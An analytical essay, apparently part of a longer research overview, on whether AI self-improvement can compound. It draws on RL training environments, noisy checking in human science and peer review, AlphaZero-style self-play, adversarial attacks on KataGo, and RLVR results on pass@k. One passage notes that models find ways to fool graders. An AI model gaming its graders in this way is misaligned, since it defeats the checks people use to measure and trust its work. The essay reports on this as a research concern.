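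The first training tasks were in mathematics and coding, and office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records is now a major area of growth. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of an expert in cross-border company buyouts who designs documents and spreadsheets for an agent to practice on, along with the criteria for success. A speaker on Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says the obstacle to automating all computer work is covering every task in the economy.

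Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quote $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. If a $1,000 task is used to score 128 attempts, it costs about $8 per attempt. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, and invertedpassion puts the whole data-generation industry at $10 billion by November 2026.

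The method depends on whether experts can write down what makes work good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests, and that the tests don't reward the better engineering decisions behind some of them. Models also find ways to fool graders, and the interviewees consistently said that resistance to this is a key mark of quality. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

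Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Several interviewees want a model to solve a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, since it learns nothing from constant failure, and one might drop a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. Every round of improvement needs more expert work if people have to write the harder replacements, but self-improvement might compound if models can write them.

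Greenblatt thinks models already do much of the work of building environments, and that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers learned what to build. He estimates that the leading companies spend ten to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied in the August debate that oil is also a small part of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt's claim, however, is about AI research, which he thinks would have lost little without the last few years' growth in expert data, while Patel was asking how a model would learn to run a company or get a bill through Congress.

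Patel doubts that intelligence is enough for such work, because a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answers that a fast learner with time to prepare would do well, and that companies can train models to learn fast by scoring them on a wide range of unfamiliar situations. Experts then wouldn't have to write tasks for every field.

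## Whether human science shows that progress can compound without cheap checking

People who doubt that compounding needs cheap checking can point to human science, where scientific and technical advances have fed later ones for centuries. For example, better vacuum pumps helped physicists discover the electron in 1897, and what they learned about electrons led to the electron microscope in the 1930s, which let biologists see viruses too small for earlier microscopes. For most of those centuries, people judged results slowly, with many mistakes and without automatic scores. If progress compounded anyway, cheap checking can't be necessary for compounding. The argument challenges only the claim that a self-improvement loop stalls without such checking.

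Patel discussed the subject in 2026 with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, because people now want to train AI on scientific discovery and need some way to recognize progress. One chapter of the interview is titled "How scientific progress outpaces its verification loops."

### Choosing theories without a rule

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn asks why scientists solve more and more problems, with growing precision, if they have no binding criteria for choosing a theory. He lists five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in producing new findings. Scientists share these criteria, but each is imprecise and they often conflict.

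Copernicus's Sun-centered astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centered system until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it more than 60 years after Copernicus's death. It also contradicted the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. This simplicity mattered to Kepler and Galileo. Kuhn writes that without such reasons for preferring the new system, nobody would have made it more accurate.

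A loop that kept only changes that raised an accuracy score would have discarded Copernicus's system. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids this mistake by keeping lower-scoring agents in its archive, but it reached its best agent within 80 automated rounds, whereas astronomers had to keep working on his unproven idea for two generations.

A formula for combining the criteria would not remove the need for judgment. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, describes earlier work that treated the problem like an election, with each criterion ranking the theories as a voter ranks candidates. This led to impossibility results like those for voting systems. Boyer Kassem proposes that scientists instead grade each theory on each criterion and then combine the grades. That makes a formula possible, but scientists still have to choose the grades, and they can reasonably disagree.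 Kuhn's answer is to trust the collective judgment of trained specialists, which leaves open why their judgment works as well as it does.

Observations limit what specialists can reasonably believe, but often don't show which assumption is wrong. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by elsiejang1, gives two examples from the work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In 1846, Uranus was not following the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury's orbit didn't match predictions either, and he again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity in 1915.

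The proposals for Neptune and Vulcan were equally well reasoned, but Neptune was easier to check. Observers in Berlin found it on the first night they looked, close to the predicted position. Vulcan would have been so near the Sun that the glare could hide it, so failing to see it was weak evidence against it, and the question stayed open for more than 50 years. A mistake can take decades to correct and still do little harm if nobody builds on it. Physics and astronomy kept advancing in the meantime, partly because few other results depended on whether Vulcan existed.

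### How scientists check each other

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that science advances because scientists keep adjusting to each other's results. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If they divided up the pieces and worked separately, hardly any pieces would fit together. Polanyi argues that scientists cut off from each other's results would likewise soon run out of worthwhile problems, and that progress would stop.

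Comparing research to a jigsaw puzzle leaves out the difficulty of judging results, because anyone can see whether a jigsaw piece fits. Polanyi says scientists judge real research by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Plausibility and value favor work that agrees with current beliefs, while originality favors work that departs from them. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes some neighboring fields. These overlaps connect all of science, and thousands of people share the work of judging it.

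Such judgments can be very quick. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than physicists thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a fault in the experiments, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they lost nothing by ignoring it. They could dismiss the paper so quickly only because they had spent years learning what to expect. He admits that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work for a time.

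Rival schools offer some protection against this. If every scientist worked on the theory that currently looked best, nobody would develop the alternatives. Rueger (1996), in *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, argues that the risk of choosing wrongly can make it rational to work on a theory that doesn't yet meet the usual standards. Kuhn had made a similar point in a 1970 postscript, which *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) calls sadly neglected. Scientists spread the risk across several theories because their shared criteria for choosing between them leave room for disagreement.

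A lot of checking also happens when people use a result. A laboratory that builds on a false finding may notice that its own experiments don't work, and an engineer who relies on a wrong formula may build a machine that fails. These people are mainly trying to do something else, so the check can take little extra work. But it may come years later, it can miss errors that don't affect the outcome, and someone still has to work out why the experiment or machine failed.

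### How noisy the judging is

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how consistent its expert reviewers are by sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they estimate that half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

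*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees in the 2021 experiment disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the verdicts contained some information, though not a lot. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first had rejected it. The committees agreed least about the best work. One would have chosen 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only three were on both lists.

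Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at identifying weak papers than the strongest ones.

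Reviewers also don't check everything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. This is one reason why the acceptance of an AI-written paper is weak evidence of its quality.

Science can tolerate noisy peer review partly because a rejected paper can be submitted elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had been published elsewhere. Suppose each journal or conference accepts a good paper half the time and a poor one 15% of the time, independently of the others. After three tries, 88% of the good papers would be published, but so would 39% of the poor ones. Good work is seldom lost, but later readers and users have to do much of the sorting of good papers from poor ones.

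Resubmitting a rejected paper helps only if reviewers make different mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some inconsistency can be useful, since reviewers who all shared the same misconception would reject the same kind of paper every time. A self-improvement loop that uses the same learned judge in every round has that problem, so resubmitting the work won't help.

Replication, which means testing a published claim again with new data, is a stricter check than review. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the largest recent effort, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. Only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant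 result with the same pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may differ in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues also replicated only positive results, so they expected the effects to shrink somewhat. Their 13 measures of success gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so even deciding whether a replication has succeeded takes some judgment.

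The replications belong to a program that began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The program also used two methods to collect people's predictions about which findings would replicate, and these were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. In these fields, experts could therefore judge a finding fairly well without repeating the study, but none of the three automated methods predicted replication consistently.

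These results support the premise that scientists work with noisy checks. They are weaker evidence that progress can compound with only noisy checks, because few people would choose the social and behavioral sciences as their main example of a field that builds on itself. Physics and chemistry would be better examples, but these replication rates don't apply to them.

### How much of the growth came from more researchers

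Science could also have advanced steadily without much compounding, if ever more people were working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) separates the number of researchers from their productivity by treating economic growth as the product of the two. It measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. In the United States, that number has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Doubling the transistor density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

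Falling productivity doesn't rule out compounding, because Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth. Their model shows what would happen if the number of researchers stayed fixed. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* the number of researchers, the growth rate is

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *αA*<sup>−*β*</sup>*S*,

where *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying both sides by *A* gives the size of each year's gain:

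d*A*/d*t* = *αSA*<sup>1−*β*</sup>.

With *S* fixed, yearly gains grow as technology improves if *β* is below 1 and shrink if it is above 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of density would make the yearly gain about 74% larger, even though the growth rate would fall by 13%. They estimate a *β* of 3.4 for the whole economy, so doubling the level of technology would cut the yearly gain to about a fifth.

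By this measure, chip technology compounded even without additional researchers, while the whole economy needed more and more of them. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether proportional growth is the right benchmark for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. That objection matters more for chips, where the growth rate falls but the gains increase, than for the whole economy, where the model implies that both would fall.

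The number of researchers grew partly because of earlier progress, since richer societies can educate and pay more scientists. Human progress may therefore have compounded by producing more researchers, who made further progress. AI could strengthen this effect, because adding computing power is faster than raising and training a scientist. But every new scientist can also judge other scientists' work, so the number of judges grew along with the number of results. If AI systems produce the results and people still judge them, only the number of results grows quickly.

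### Whether science is a fair comparison

Even if human science compounded without easy checking, it did so slowly. Productivity in the American economy has grown by about 1.5% a year, doubling every 47 years. People who discuss AI self-improvement usually want to know what will happen within months or a few years. A loop that advanced at the pace of ordinary science would contradict Catalini's claim that loops with slow feedback stop, but not his weaker claim about their speed.

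Some fields have moved much faster, and the statistician David Donoho thinks shared, automatic measurement is a large part of the reason. His paper *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the speed of machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on a common task with a numerical score and a public ranking. A researcher can reproduce another team's experiment within minutes, change something, and see whether the score improves. He argues that machine learning could have made similar progress with other methods if deep learning had not taken off in 2012.

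This would help explain how machine learning advanced so quickly even though its leading conference chose papers so inconsistently. Researchers who could run the code themselves didn't have to trust a committee. If Donoho is right, the NeurIPS experiments are poor evidence that progress can rely on noisy human judgment, because much of the useful checking took place outside the conference.

Donoho compares fields, though, and machine learning also had enormous investment and rapidly growing computing power. Researchers in protein structure prediction had competed on a common task since the 1990s, but the large jump in performance came only after machine learning brought new ideas more than two decades later. Crop yields are also easy to measure, although each test takes a growing season. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* between 2.5 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, apart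 from one estimate for cotton that is below zero. Easy measurement alone evidently doesn't prevent ideas from getting much harder to find.

Donoho doesn't think scores are enough either. A competition winner may have found a lucky combination of small changes that nobody learns anything from, and other researchers have to recognize which advances matter. Teams in the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest, had shared data and a score, but they generally didn't share their code, so they couldn't build directly on each other's work.

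Defenders of the checking thesis can also reply that a delayed check is still a check. Observers looked for Vulcan, other laboratories eventually repeat some experiments, and machines built on bad theories fail. This is a good reply to the view that science advanced on opinion alone, but it drops the requirement that checks be cheap. If a test that takes 50 years and many skilled people counts, the thesis requires only that someone eventually finds out whether the results are right.

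The claim that every loop without cheap checking must stall is therefore too strong. The wider history of science and technology refutes it, provided the growing supply of researchers counts as part of the loop. Chip technology doesn't, because anyone can measure a chip's density. Human science is still consistent with the narrower claim that a loop needs checks that keep up with its proposals if it is to compound within months or a few years, because science's slow checks were spread over decades and the number of people who could make them kept growing.

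## Whether perfect checking gives endless improvement: self-play in games

Human science advanced with slow and unreliable checks, whereas the rules of a board game determine the winner immediately and without error. If a self-improvement loop needed only good checking, a program that trains by playing against itself should keep improving for as long as it runs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the best-known programs of this kind, became far stronger than any human player, but their progress slowed.

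### How the training loop works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. AlphaGo Zero starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p*<sub>*a*</sub> for each move *a*, and a value *v*, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

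Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the value into its estimate for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest

*Q*<sub>*a*</sub> + *kp*<sub>*a*</sub>√*N* / (1 + *N*<sub>*a*</sub>),

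where *Q*<sub>*a*</sub> is the average value found so far after move *a*, *N*<sub>*a*</sub> is the number of times the search has tried that move, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *k* is a constant. At first the search mostly tries the moves that the network rates as probable. As tries accumulate, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on moves that have led to good positions. Each move's share of the tries becomes the search's own probability for it, *π*<sub>*a*</sub>.

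Suppose the network gives 60% to a capture and 10% to a quiet defensive move. The search tries the capture first, finds a reply that wins the opponent a large group of stones, and turns to the defensive move. It might end with 15% for the capture and 70% for the defense.

The search therefore plays better than the network that guides it, and its results can be used to train the network. It applies the same network to many positions instead of one, and a mistake is often easier to detect a few moves later, when its consequences are on the board. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the exact result.

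To produce training data, the program plays whole games against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. Every position then comes with the search's probabilities *π* and the final result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>.

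- (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicts 0.6 and the player loses, the penalty is 2.56. A prediction of −0.9 would have cost 0.01.
- −Σ *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. In the example, it pushes the network to raise the defensive move from 10% towards 70%.
- *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup> penalizes large weights, with a small constant *c*, so that the network doesn't simply memorize its training games.

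The retrained network guides the next round of searches. Better guidance makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better training targets, so each gain helps produce the next. AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network in 400 games against the current best one and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them.

### What the programs achieved

Silver and colleagues measured progress in Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is

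1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*r*<sub>*j*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)/400</sup>),

so a lead of 200 points means scoring about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version whose training had started from human games. The final network was rated only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search.

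AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games, but it dropped the 400-game test and always generated self-play games with the latest network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported training times of nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training, and then won 155 games out of 1,000 against it, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

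Scoring each of these games by its rules took almost no computing power, but playing them took a lot. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and only 16 to train the network.

### Why the curves flatten

Improvement in a game can stop because play is already perfect. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, sizes at which an existing program plays perfectly, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, starting at random play, rising steadily and then levelling off, and the best models matched the perfect program.

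Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card, and each step up in board size required about seven times as much computing. If that rule held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much computing as on 9×9. The ceiling of perfect play therefore explains the plateau on small boards, but probably not the slowdown in Go.

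Progress also slows long before the ceiling. During the steady climb, the best Hex rating achievable with a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in that compute. With a constant supply of compute, a program on this trend line would gain 500 points between hour 1 and hour 10, and another 500 between hour 10 and hour 100. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to single-player tasks, using Elo ratings from simulated contests between agents.

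Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, roughly as in Hex. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same idea as a baseline, since independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing. The gain in Hex is slightly larger. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a gain of about 220 points for the same increase in Connect Four and Pentago. A self-play loop can therefore build on its own gains and still benefit less from extra computing than independent sampling does.

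Whether this counts as compounding depends partly on the scale used to measure strength. Elo is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If strength is measured in odds instead, Jones's slope means that strength grows as computing to the power 1.25, so each extra unit of computing adds slightly more than the last. In Connect Four and Pentago the power is 0.55, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Neither is exponential growth, which would appear as a straight line on a graph of Elo against time.

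Win rates level off even when strength keeps increasing. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that a win rate can't exceed 100%, while strength relative to a fixed opponent may have no upper limit in some games. Going from a 99% win rate to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but about 400 Elo points. For someone who only wants to beat human chess players, further gains in strength no longer matter, because a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

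Network size also limits improvement. When Neumann and Gros trained networks until they had nearly stopped improving, making a network ten times larger added about 350 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. They note that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero end in long stretches with very little improvement. If the pattern from their small games also holds for Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training compute. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the network size, which people chose at the start and self-play couldn't change.

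Larger networks don't always help, though. In a later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones in checkers and the African game Oware. Many lines of play in these games lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks got better at late positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more.

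The same study helps explain why each new game teaches the network less. A few positions come up constantly and most are rare. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is its rank, so the 1,000th most common position appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Networks learned the common positions best, even though a conventional solver could solve the rare ones much faster. Once a network has learned the common positions, most of a new game repeats what it knows. The loss function has the same effect, because its two main terms leave almost nothing to correct when the network already predicts the result and agrees with the search.

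Elo ratings can also misstate progress, since they depend on who plays whom. In chess, strong players often draw, which compresses the gaps between their ratings. The gaps can instead be exaggerated when a program plays only closely related programs. According to the website of KataGo, an open-source Go program, its ratings might be mildly inflated because its networks played only other KataGo networks. Neumann and Gros tested for this problem in Connect Four by adding opponents based on a perfect solver, and the slope hardly changed. But ratings also rely on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones, which fails badly in Go.

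### Weak players that beat KataGo

KataGo trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about passing and trained another attacker, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's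 network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

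KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then almost never won, but training it further restored much of its success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that ring attacks also beat later KataGo networks and two other defenses. One defense was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, to test whether KataGo's network type caused the weakness.

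| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo before any defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
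| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the defenses, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defenses did help, though. For example, one new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. But in December 2023 KataGo also lost to a completely different attack, in which it needlessly gives away two stones.

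The rules of Go correctly determined the winner of each of KataGo's training games, but knowing who won those games doesn't show whether KataGo plays well against everyone. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot, so neither exploits it and training never corrects it. With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause of the blind spot, though they haven't proved it. Idealized self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but programs that learn from a limited sample of games aren't guaranteed to do so.

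Go's rules make it easy to check who won a game, but checking whether any opponent can beat a program takes a lot of work. During the nine rounds, finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing as training it to resist them.

Newer studies of other games report similar results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that card-playing agents closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although it ran that test only once per agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies self-play agents in small games, including simplified poker, while an adversary takes away some of their options. The agents did badly when the adversary removed the most important options, and further training didn't help them recover.

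### What carries over to AI research

Self-play is strong evidence that a loop with a reliable check can go far beyond human ability without human examples. The diminishing returns seen in self-play may also apply to AI self-improvement, at least while the training method stays fixed. The blind spots may too, because an AI system that tests its successors only on problems it invents could miss the same faults every time.

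The comparison is weaker in other respects. Go has a fixed goal, whereas AI researchers often have to decide what a better model should be able to do. Language models that set their own tasks can at least vary what they practice. AlphaGo Zero could also simulate future moves with almost no computation, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. AI research has no such simulator, so finding out what a change to a training method does usually means training a model.

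A program like AlphaGo Zero also can't redesign its own training by enlarging its network, rewriting the loss function or inventing a better search. Between the three-day and 40-day runs, Silver and colleagues chose a larger network and retuned the search settings. KataGo's training history gives an idea of how much such changes matter. It reports that improved methods let a run that began in December 2019 overtake an earlier 19-day run in 12 to 14 days, and that after about five months the new run was more than 700 Elo points stronger. In September 2026, the KataGo website reported that training was going well with new transformer networks, another change that people made.

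The flattening of self-play is therefore weak evidence that AI research would flatten if AI systems did the redesigning. But it does show that a perfect check isn't enough by itself to sustain improvement, since these loops slowed down well short of perfect play. AI research could also have feedback that Go lacks. A stronger Go program is no better at designing training methods, but a stronger language model might be, and it could then help train a still stronger one.

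An experiment could test whether that feedback is enough. An AI system would redesign its own training method for several rounds, each with the same computing budget and no human changes, and each new version would carry out the next redesign. The test of success would have to be as reliable as the rules of Go, leave plenty of room for improvement, and include new problems or opponents from outside the loop. If the gains grew from round to round, a reliable check and the freedom to redesign would be enough for compounding, at least over that range. If the gains shrank while there was still plenty of room for improvement on the test, something other than checking would be limiting them.

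## Whether training on checkable rewards creates new ability

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing before it practices on problems with checkable answers. It may already be able to solve many of those problems occasionally. If practice only makes these successes more frequent, the gains will stop once the model solves those problems every time. For self-improvement to compound, practice would also have to enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve at all before.

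Training on checkable rewards usually means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier, such as a program that compares final answers with the correct ones, assigns the rewards. The base model is the model before this training.

### Group relative policy optimization

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives answer *i* a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out how much better each answer did than the rest of its group. This number is the answer's advantage:

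*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*).

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights in proportion to these numbers, making the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly.

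If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this affects the problems that could extend the model's abilities, because the model fails them every time. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>.

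| Model's success rate on a problem | Groups of eight that teach it something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 98% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

On a fixed set of problems, early gains speed up later ones. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 2% makes useful groups almost 19 times as common. But the effect reverses as the model masters the problems, and progress levels off unless it gets harder ones. Problems the model never solves don't contribute to these gains.

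### Whether the base model could already do it

To find out which problems were already within a base model's reach, researchers let it try each one many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A success rate of 2% gives a pass@100 of 87%. The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

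A model that does worse on the first attempt can solve more problems over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 2% on one attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99% and the trained model still solves 60%.

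Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained with RLVR. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks and sets of coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them.

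In a more controlled experiment, they trained one Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other training algorithms gave similar results. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR sharpens abilities the base model already has and narrows their range somewhat. Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model, widened the range.

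They suggest an explanation that also accounts for the difference from Go. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting from scratch would almost never produce a correct solution, so it needs the patterns it learned from human writing. But those patterns also keep its attempts close to what it has already learned. In Go, every game has a winner, even when both players are terrible, so training can always start from scratch.

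In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 competition problems, this raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly matching the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright," as the trained model did, raised it to 13.2%. This suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed. But using its own most likely token at the same positions reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices at those few positions accounted for much of the improvement.

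### Longer training and missing skills

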